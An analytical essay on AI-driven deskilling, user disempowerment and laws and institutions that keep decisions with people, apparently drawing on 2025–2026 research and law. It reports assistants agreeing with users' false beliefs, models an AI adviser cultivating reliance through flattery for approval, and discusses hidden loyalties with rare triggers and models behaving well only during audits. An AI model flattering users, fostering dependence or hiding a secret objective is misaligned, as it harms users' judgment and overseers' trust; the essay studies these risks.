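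Neither study covers doctors who never learned to work without AI. The Norwegian doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

### Learning with an AI at hand

Experiments on learning are much shorter, but researchers can assign access to AI at random, which removes most of the confounding. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with a total of 1,222 participants. Some could consult GPT-5, which already had the correct answers, while they worked on arithmetic or reading comprehension problems. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

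The effect size in the table is the difference between the groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Task | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Effect size | Skipped, after AI and never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% and 7% |
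| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% and 1% |

The second experiment is the most reliable. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second, everyone first took a short test without help, and the gap between the groups shrank by more than half. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

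Results also varied with how people used the AI. In the second experiment, the 61 percent who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had AI. Those who had access but ignored it solved 89 percent. Ignoring the AI cannot have taught them more than the control group learned without it, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Such differences may also explain some of the gap between people who asked for hints or explanations and those who asked for answers.

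The participants probably missed some practice and became less willing to make an effort, since fifteen minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to make anyone forget fractions. Nobody paid them for right answers, and a person whose job or patient depended on the answer might try harder. Liu and colleagues also tested them immediately, so the effect might have worn off by the next day.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to do a task with an unfamiliar software library, some of them with AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those with AI scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz without it (an effect size of 0.74) and did not finish the task significantly faster. Those who had handed the work to the AI did worst. Screen recordings suggested that people who stayed engaged with the problem learned more, although they had chosen their own way of working.

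AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes found that students who had access to an AI assistant while studying did better on a later test without it. A smaller gain remained after a week. The gain was 0.27 standard deviations across 211 participants, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), and mainly people who asked the assistant to explain concepts benefited. People who had it write text for them lost their advantage when they could no longer use it. These results call for some caution because students with AI were also more likely to break the rules of the first test.

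*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what people do while help is available. Its 124 participants solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in the right order. For 20 minutes in the middle of the experiment, two of the three groups could give up a small part of their score to learn where one object belonged. The help was always correct.

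Almost everyone got better at the puzzles, so the effect was slower learning, not a loss of skill. The group without AI sped up by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, the group with expensive AI help by 1.66, and the group with cheap help by 1.32. The difference between the no-AI and cheap-help groups was only weakly significant. Final accuracy was about the same in all three groups, but the group with cheap help took longer over each puzzle.

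People who spent a larger share of their time thinking before asking for help improved more, but the number of times they asked did not predict improvement. For an otherwise average person, one extra minute of independent work out of the 20 was associated with about 1.5 percent higher accuracy and 2.5 percent faster answers later. That estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, and Wu and colleagues did not assign people to think for longer, so the extra thinking may not have caused the improvement. But the result fits the other experiments. People seem to keep learning if they try a problem first and use AI to understand it.

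People may not do so at work. Most of Liu and colleagues' participants asked for the answer, and an official with 60 cases a day has more reason to do the same. The official's manager might not notice. In the puzzle experiment, people's results with AI overstated how well they could do on their own, so an office that records only assisted results can't tell from them how well its staff would manage without the system.

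### What pilots practise

Airlines have the longest record of skilled people supervising automation, and regulators require pilots to keep practising. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, in an aircraft or an approved simulator, and must pass regular proficiency checks. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often.

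One reason was a series of accidents in which crews handled the aircraft badly after the automation disengaged. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but the crew did not understand what was happening and pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

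This fits the main finding that Margondai and colleagues take from aviation research. Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots largely keep the hand movements of flying, even after years of flying with automation. They are more likely to lose the ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. But manual skill can suffer too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots flying a landing approach by hand, and long-haul pilots, who get less practice, did worse.

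Compulsory practice therefore seems to preserve the skills that pilots practise, but a routine landing gives them little experience of diagnosing a rare failure. No airline has exempted half its pilots from the practice rules as a test, so nobody knows how much of the surviving skill is due to those rules. The thinking skills that pilots seem to lose first make up nearly the whole job of a judge or loan officer.

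Van de Sande and colleagues propose something similar for hospitals. Doctors would regularly work without the AI, on patients or in a simulator, and the hospital would measure their results with and without it separately. They accept that doctors may sensibly shift attention to other parts of the job, as long as somebody keeps the skills needed when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

If doctors kept in practice by doing one colonoscopy in 20 without AI, they would miss adenomas in about 4 more patients per 1,000, based on the figures from the 44 trials. The true number may be lower because, as Budzyń and colleagues argue, some doctors in those trials may have done worse without AI only because they had got used to it. Practising on simulators avoids the risk to patients, but somebody has to pay for the simulators and give doctors time to use them.

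### 1.5 million conversations

People can also stop using their own judgment outside work. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and another, Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Sharma and colleagues define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the researchers measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would push a person in one of these directions. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's belief that the government is following them, declare that the user's partner is toxic,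 or write a break-up message for the user to send.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. Moderate and severe cases were concentrated in personal matters, making up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those about health or society and culture. Software development accounted for about 40 percent of all use, and fewer than 1 percent of those conversations raised concern.

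An AI model did the rating. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, which is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether anyone became more dependent over several months.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, most likely because the assistant had given them what they wanted. They had usually asked for a verdict or a script, and when the assistant encouraged false beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing with the user. Ratings were lower than average from people who had acted on the advice and regretted it, but higher than average from people who had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users' short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term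 interests, though they acknowledge that many people may simply like to defer.

Most of these users had not lost any ability. Someone who lets an AI write to their partner can still write a letter. Sharma and colleagues also do not count every lost skill as disempowerment. Their example is people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. That is reasonable as long as GPS works. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable the satellites.

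### How advice can turn into control

An AI that only gives advice seems safe, because people can ignore it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine what could happen over a long series of conversations. The model mainly tracks the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. Messages that build reliance, for instance by flattering the person, raise that share. In the general version of the model, the share falls again when such messages stop.

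The adviser's reward is the person's approval. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so the person approves of it a little less now. But people who rely on the adviser second-guess it less and approve of it more, so the adviser gets extra approval in every later round. Building reliance increases the adviser's total reward only if the relationship lasts long enough for these later gains to outweigh the initial loss.

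In Oberman's numerical example, an adviser who sends such a message loses 0.1 units of approval and then gains 0.01 units in each later round, with each round counting 5 percent less than the one before. In a 15-round session, a message sent in the first round gains 0.097 units over the remaining 14 rounds, which is less than the initial loss. In a 16-round session, it gains 0.102 units, which is more than the loss. The extra round alone therefore changes the adviser's best strategy.

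This is why a safety check at launch could miss the problem. Early on, the person follows little of the advice, so no single message can do much. Later messages can do more because the earlier ones built up reliance. Oberman shows that a firm limit on how much of the advice a person follows would also limit how much control they could lose. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough would remove its reason to build reliance. Neither measure would reverse what had already happened. For example, a farmer who had sold the herd on an AI's advice would not get it back when the AI's memory was wiped.

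Oberman calls the central equation a caricature, and the model contains no data about real people. The high ratings that Sharma and colleagues found are consistent with the model's assumption that reliance brings approval, but they are not a test of it. The model also leaves out the loss of skill. Wiping the AI's memory might end the person's habit of obeying, but it could not restore an ability that had faded from disuse.

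### From a few months to a generation

The experiments on learning lasted from 15 minutes to a week, and the Polish doctors had used AI for three months at most. Such studies can show that an effect exists and which habits make it better or worse, but they provide much less evidence about effects over a career. If AI reduced doctors' unassisted detection rate by 1 percent of its value each year, a rate of 28.4 percent would fall to 28.3 percent after three months, a change too small for any affordable study to detect. After 30 years, the rate would be 21 percent.

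Short studies could also exaggerate the danger, because people may rely on a new tool too much at first and then learn when to check it. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' skills. But calculators replaced much less of pupils' thinking than current AI can.

AI researchers have paid little attention to the question. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling.

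A study starting with trainees would come closest to settling this question. Researchers would randomly assign whole training programmes to one of three plans: trainees would use AI from their first day, learn to work unaided before they got it, or use it from the start but spend a fixed part of each month without it. Researchers would test everyone once a year for at least ten years, using recorded colonoscopies so that the tests didn't affect patients' care. Some tests would have no AI, and others would have an AI that was sometimes wrong. Each hospital would also rehearse a week without the system once a year.

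To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-percentage-point fall from the Polish starting rate, each group would need about 3,400 recordings, or 50 each for 68 doctors, and more in practice because doctors differ. If the trainees who had AI from the start kept up with the others on every test, there would be much less reason to fear that a profession will never learn to judge for itself. If they fell behind only when the AI was wrong, training could focus on those cases. If they fell behind everywhere and did not catch up after several months without AI, hospitals would have to decide how many doctors to keep training the old way, and do so while enough teachers were still working.

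## Laws that reserve decisions for people

Doctors, judges and officials will keep their skills only if they still have decisions to make, and their employers may be under pressure to hand those decisions to AI. A law can prevent that handover by reserving a decision for a person. Older laws rarely did so, because only people could make the decisions. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that the American doctrines protecting people's liberties and their access to benefits are based on the assumption that a human makes the decision.

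Legislators who want to make the requirement explicit have four main designs to choose from.

| Design | Who can invoke it | What counts as compliance | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right to have a person decide | The person affected | Somebody with the power to change the result considers the case | An official signs whatever the system recommends |
| A duty of human oversight | Mainly a regulator | The overseer has the tools, training and authority to step in | The overseer has no time to use them |
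| A ban on AI in a role | A regulator, or sometimes a party to the case | A person makes the decision | AI does everything up to the decision, or a company calls the service something else |
| An expiry date on AI's authority | Nobody has to | The legislature votes to renew the authority, or it ends | Renewal is automatic, or nobody is left who can do the work |

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

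The best-known right to a human decision is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. Refusing someone a loan or a benefit would normally count.

The article has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the result, give their own side and demand that a human step in. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

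The weak point of Article 22 is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If one clerk's approval were enough to exempt a decision, any company could easily avoid the rule. Europe's data protection authorities therefore advised in 2018 that human review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA withheld the details and argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

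The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

The judgment is valuable because it considers who influenced the refusal in practice as well as who had formal authority over it. But the court did not define "strongly". A bank that refuses 95 percent of applicants with poor scores probably relies strongly on the scores, while one that refuses 60 percent might not. A bank could also try to escape the rule by having its staff overrule a few more scores, whether or not they had read the files.

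The European Commission proposed changes to the regulation on November 19, 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early compromise draft among the member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the Parliament were still to come. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

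### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead requires companies to build "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that help decide on benefits, credit, hiring and court cases. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse a result, and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024).

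These duties do not apply yet. Most of them were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they will apply to uses such as benefits and hiring from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements.

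Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A benefits agency that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies.

The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14, but they weakened a related duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

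In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the unusual requirement that overseers stay aware of their own bias. The requirement falls mainly on the company that supplies the system, and they argue that this does not adequately address system design and working conditions as causes of bias. For example, an official may know about automation bias but have only four minutes for each file. They also expect the requirement to be hard to enforce.

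Article 14 sets its strictest rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match in one of those fields could lead to somebody being detained.

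Someone who suspects a violation can complain to a regulator. Article 22 sometimes entitles people to have an official reconsider their case, but Article 14 does not.

### India's draft rules for courts

The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), published on June 3, would bar courts from reaching any judgment through AI alone. AI could advise on a verdict or sentence, but a judge would have to evaluate the question independently. Courts could not use AI at all to score people's risk of fleeing or reoffending or to assess a witness's credibility. Wisconsin, by contrast, lets judges consult such risk scores when sentencing. Nobody could relax the Indian bans, though a chief justice could relax most of the other rules.

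The rules are not yet in force. The Supreme Court of India extended the period for comments to July 15, and the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026) still described them as a draft in late November. Even after the court adopts a final version, the chief justice of each high court will decide when it takes effect there.

The draft leaves AI a good deal of influence. Courts could use it to summarise documents, find precedents and help decide which cases to hear first. India has more than 50 million pending cases, so a low place in the queue could hurt a litigant almost as much as losing. Users may skip checking the AI's output if they record their reasons. A court that refuses an AI tool must also give written reasons, because the draft presumes in favour of adoption.

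Enforcement could also be stronger. A litigant harmed by a banned use would apply to the same court that had used the AI, though other legal remedies would remain open. Courts would audit their own systems and could not show an outside auditor the code or data. But every high court would have to keep a plan for working without AI, by hand if necessary, and test it periodically.

Some lawyers would reserve judging for people however good AI becomes. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argues that a judge's moral and emotional response is part of the job, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He also thinks that people will accept losing a case less readily if the judge is a machine. This second argument may not last, since the experiments by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that an AI judge seemed fairer if it held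 a hearing. His argument about moral and emotional response doesn't depend on what people will accept, but it would not persuade someone who cares only about accurate results.

### American state laws

Several American states require insurers to have a person make decisions to refuse medical treatment. Under a California law that took effect in January 2025, only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may decide that a treatment is not medically necessary, and an insurer's AI may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 bars automated systems from making such refusals, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually. Insurers in all three states can still use AI to approve treatment.

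A doctor can sign a decision without considering the case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months using an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account. California's law would help a patient in such a case only if regulators examined how the doctors worked. Federal law also largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover more than 60 percent of workers with employer insurance.

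Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Licensed therapists there may use AI for paperwork, but they may not let it talk to clients as a therapist or make therapeutic decisions, and each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada introduced a similar ban a month earlier. These laws are much easier to apply to a product sold as therapy than to a general chatbot that somebody consults about their depression.

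States have done less to reserve employment decisions for people. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that October. An Illinois law in effect since January 2026 requires employers to tell workers about certain uses of AI and forbids discriminatory uses, but it doesn't require a person to decide. From January 2027, California's privacy rules will let people opt out of some automated decisions about employment, unless the business offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result.

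Federal policy could undo some of these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not itself repeal any of them.

### Expiry dates

When a legal arrangement has an expiry date, the people who want to keep it have to win a vote. From 1689, England's Parliament authorised army discipline for about a year at a time, which made it difficult for a king to keep an army without summoning Parliament. Part of the US government's power to collect business records in security investigations lapsed in March 2020 because politicians could not agree to renew it.

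Whether an AI system keeps its authority past a deadline can depend heavily on what the law says will happen if nobody acts. Suppose a divided legislature has only a 30 percent chance of passing any law about a benefits system before the deadline. Whichever default the law sets, ending the system's authority or continuing it, then has at least a 70 percent chance of taking effect. The AI Act has the weaker kind of expiry clause, in which authority continues by default, though the clause covers the European Commission's power to adjust the rules, not decisions by AI. That power lasts five years and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the member states object.

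An expiry date also fails if letting the authority lapse would do the public too much harm. If an agency has dismissed everyone who could assess a claim, a vote against renewal would stop people's benefits. For the expiry date to work, the agency would need trained staff, regular practice without the system and a rehearsed handover. Even then, a legislature might renew the authority each time without looking closely.

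### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee automated decisions. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed systems seem safe enough to adopt and by letting agencies blame front-line staff when those systems fail.

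Green would require an agency to show, before adopting a system, that using an algorithm is appropriate, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve.

The experiments on reviewers largely support Green's first claim, at least for hurried people with no help in checking. But his objection is weaker if an agency changes these conditions, for example by giving reviewers more time. If the benefits officer described earlier had 40 minutes for every case, the officer would handle 12 a day instead of 60, and the agency would need five times as many officers.

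Officers could also record their own answer before seeing the system's. Doing this for a random tenth of claims would show how often they and the system disagree. Somebody would then have to investigate the disagreements, since either side could be wrong.

Planted errors would test the reviewers directly. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using X-ray machines that sometimes add the image of a weapon to a harmless bag. An officer who received one claim a day with a deliberately wrong recommendation would see about 220 in a year. If the officer caught 80 percent of them, the margin of error on that rate would be about five percentage points, which is small enough to identify somebody who approves everything.

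Agencies could publish how often appeals succeed. According to the health research organisation KFF, patients appealed fewer than 12 percent of the treatment refusals that private Medicare insurers issued in 2023, but more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded at least partly. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the figure does not mean that most refusals were wrong. It is still a good reason for a regulator to look at the refusals that nobody appealed.

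Finally, a different person, with no earlier decision to defend, could hear the appeal and start from the original documents instead of the system's summary. The Robodebt tribunal shows that this is not enough if each ruling corrects only one case, so the appeal body would also need the power to order an agency to fix the same mistake for everyone.

These measures would be expensive, and agencies usually adopt AI to save money. Green could fairly reply that a government unwilling to pay for effective oversight should not claim to have it. His proposal to require evidence before adoption is compatible with these measures and would give agencies a reason to try them.

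### What it costs to keep people deciding

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims a year, and its officials get 8 percent wrong while an AI system would get 3 percent wrong. Reserving every decision for officials would cause 5,000 more mistakes a year. If the officials can decide only 90,000 claims a year, 30,000 people will be waiting after three years, and a new claimant will wait about four months.

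A law could reduce these problems by reserving only refusals for people, as the states have done for medical treatment. If the system approved 80,000 claims immediately and sent the other 20,000 to officials, there would be no queue. The agency would pay some people who did not qualify, and officials could still reject some who did. The law would also have to cover delay, as California's does, or the system could keep asking for documents instead of refusing a claim.

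The designs also differ in whether they let people choose a machine's decision. A litigant might reasonably prefer GPT-5, which followed the law far more reliably than the judges did in Posner and Saran's car-crash case, but a ban would deny them that choice. A right to a human decision lets people who trust the machine keep its answer, but it doesn't help those who don't know about the right or are too ill or frightened to use it. The argument for a ban is therefore strongest where the people affected are least able to complain and AI is only slightly more accurate.

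### One refused benefit

Suppose a care worker in an EU country applies to renew her housing benefit in December 2026. The agency's AI system counts a €3,000 loan from her brother as income and recommends refusing the application. Her bank statement labels the transfer as a loan, but the system's summary leaves this out. An official reads the summary and approves the refusal two minutes later.

If she invokes Article 22, the agency will answer that an official made the decision. She could cite the SCHUFA judgment to argue that the official drew strongly on the recommendation, especially if officials hardly ever reject one. But SCHUFA supplied its score to a separate lender, so a court would have to extend the reasoning to a recommendation made within one agency. If she won and a person then heard her side, the refusal would probably be overturned, but the case could take years and she has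 to pay her rent now.

Article 14 would not help her because it does not yet apply. Even when it does, the agency might comply by giving the official a button to reject the recommendation and training in how to use it. She would have had a better chance if the designers had put the relevant line of the bank statement next to the recommendation.

A ban on AI in benefit decisions would probably have changed the result if the official had to read the bank statement. A ban that still allowed AI summaries, as India's draft does for courts, might not have changed it. An expiry date on the system's authority would have come too late for her, though her case and others like it might persuade the legislature not to renew that authority.

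A right to be heard before the benefit stopped would have given her the best chance. The agency would have told her that it was counting the €3,000 as income and kept paying for 30 days while a different official heard her explanation and looked at the statement. The agency would have paid an extra month's housing benefit, and the second official would have spent perhaps an hour on the case. Judge Van Sickle ordered a similar procedure for the North Dakota farmers in 1983, when people made all the decisions.

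## Dividing control of AI and its income

The care worker's right to a hearing helps only if a court can make the agency respect it. Every law that reserves a decision for a person likewise depends on somebody strong enough to enforce it against a government or company that would rather use its AI. Some proposed safeguards therefore try to divide control of the AI or of the money it earns, so that no small group ends up with most of either.

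### Asking Congress first

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026), O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter expect AI to reach the federal workforce eventually. Federal employees can refuse a president's unlawful orders, as Berlin's civil servants refused Kapp's. AI may also weaken less formal checks on national security agencies, such as leaks and tension between agencies, according to the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*.

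In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) suggests a partial replacement. Congress would list the government functions most open to abuse, which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home. Using an AI system in those functions would be illegal unless Congress passed a law approving that system. The president would have to describe the system, its safeguards and test results, who could use it, and for what purposes. Congress could attach conditions, such as an expiry date. It would approve narrow AI tools and testing in advance so that routine work could continue.

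The idea resembles the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate doesn't vote on every clerk, because one bad clerk can do only limited harm. But a single AI system might do the work of a whole department, and O'Keefe thinks its design would matter at least as much as the choice of department head. His example is a system that searches mortgage applications, camera footage and purchased data for signs of crime. It might find thousands of real offences, but a government could use it only against its opponents.

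Members of Congress would need their own experts and computers to judge such a system. O'Keefe proposes a congressional office with separate staff for the majority and the minority, so the opposition would have advisers it trusted. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends sharing strong AI among several independent institutions. Courts would need the same help. If a lending agency used AI to choose which farms to liquidate, a judge's experts could rerun a sample of cases without the quota and count how many farms would have survived.

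Setting up O'Keefe's scheme would require the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. After that, either house could block a deployment by not approving it. O'Keefe accepts that a polarised, slow Congress might deprive the government of useful tools. But a president whose party controlled both houses might win approval for almost any deployment. The minority party's experts could publicise a flaw but could not stop the vote.

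Enforcement is another weak point, because the prosecutors who would bring criminal cases work for the president. O'Keefe compares his penalties with those of the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not granted. That law has carried criminal penalties for more than a century, but nobody is known to have been convicted under it. Giving more offices access to powerful AI models also creates more places where somebody could steal or misuse them.

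### Looking for a hidden loyalty

Separate copies of a model would not protect Congress from the president if the model secretly favoured one of them or its developer. An auditor can look for a secret loyalty by questioning the model, studying its internal activity, and searching the training data and the record of who changed that data.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and did not find it.

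Questioning alone is a poor way to find a hidden loyalty in an AI, because the loyalty may appear only in rare situations. If one prompt in a million triggers it, 100,000 random prompts have only about a 10 percent chance of including such a prompt. An auditor can improve the odds by trying likely triggers, such as a disputed election, but whoever planted the loyalty will have looked for a trigger that is hard to guess.

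Developers would therefore have to give auditors internal access, and governments could make this a condition of buying the model. Even then, a superintelligence might behave well only during the audit. The auditors' own AI tools might also have the same loyalty if they were built on the suspect model or its predecessor.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

A "law-following" AI system would refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The Institute for Law & AI hosted a workshop on the idea at Cambridge in August 2025. Supporters want governments to require such systems in some settings. Congress could do this through its rules on what agencies may buy.

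An AI system that refuses an unlawful order must keep refusing when an official rewords it. Suppose a system accepts an unlawful order 1 percent of the time. If an official tries 200 wordings and the outcomes are statistically independent, the chance that the system accepts at least one is about 87 percent. A soldier who repeatedly received the same unlawful order might warn somebody. The AI system would need to do so too, and an independent body would need to read the warnings.

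It is harder to settle who decides what the law requires. If the system defers to the government's lawyers, a president can get round the law by obtaining a favourable legal opinion. If it relies on its own reading of the law, a company's product can overrule an elected government. Deferring to judges avoids both problems, but a ruling may take years. O'Keefe supports law-following AI but expects that the law will always have gaps and that clever systems will be good at finding them. He therefore wants Congress to assess a system's general character, as senators do with a nominee.

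### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic has tried to address those gaps itself. Its constitution, which explains how the company wants its Claude models to behave and why, has passages on illegitimate concentrations of power. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic wants Claude's refusals to replace those that soldiers and officials might have made during a seizure of power.

Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, it should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, voters and the press can still hold the person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. Anthropic also wants Claude to support checks and balances that no law requires. Helping with the most extreme seizures of power is on a short list of things Claude should never do, however good the argument for doing so seems.

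Nobody outside Anthropic can enforce the whole document. The company writes it, trains the models on it and judges how well the training worked. The document covers Anthropic's general-access models and allows for specialised ones that do not fully fit it. Anthropic also wants Claude not to resist retraining. This is a sensible precaution against a misaligned model, but it means the company could train the refusals away. Anthropic says it has internal mechanisms to prevent such misuse and hopes to make them easier for outsiders to trust. A customer whose contract included the document could sue over a breach, and a consumer regulator might act against a false public claim. A citizen whom the model had harmed with the customer's full approval would find the document much harder to enforce.

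In a dispute with the US Department of Defense, Anthropic refused to allow the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) reports that the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would bar Pentagon contractors from doing business with the company. On March 26, 2026, a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction.

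Anthropic had refused its own government and needed a court to protect it. But its refusal bound only itself, and the department could look for another supplier. Goodwin and Salem object that dependence on private AI moves policy from Congress and the civil service into procurement contracts, where the public has no input. That objection holds even for people who agree with both of Anthropic's limits.

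### The Digital Gorilla

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think governments struggle with AI partly because the law treats it as a product, a platform or infrastructure. Their "Digital Gorilla" proposal would count some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, because of what the systems do. A system that approves loans, for example, has power over borrowers whether or not it is conscious. Calling it an actor would not make it a legal person.

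Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues distinguish five kinds of power: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. A model that advised every farm lender might have several of these at once, because it would influence who got money, what counted as evidence of good farming and whether the government took a farmer's herd. A regulator who treated the model as a product might check its error rate and overlook how much power it had. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want the four actors to check one another, with authority divided among several centres, as in a federation.

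No single vote could put this proposal into effect, because legislatures, regulators and courts would each have to change how they assign responsibility. The proposal also assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy. It might make it easier for companies to avoid blame, since they could point to the AI as an actor in its own right.

The comparison with branches of government has another problem. James Madison, who helped write the US Constitution, expected ambitious senators to check the other branches by defending the Senate's powers, on which their own standing depended. Alignment researchers are trying to prevent AI systems from defending their own powers in this way. A system that defends its owner's powers instead is an extension of the enterprise and adds no independent check.

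### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's October 26, 2026 filing to sell shares to the public sets out who would control the company, a leading AI developer. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two special shares that carry votes but no right to profits.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one of them and uses it to elect a majority of the board. Four of the trust's five seats are filled, one by Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The trustees cannot set strategy or run the company day to day, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), so they depend mainly on the directors they choose.

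A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the other special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders split the other 49.9 percent, however many shares they buy. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, but doing so would not reduce the founders' voting control.

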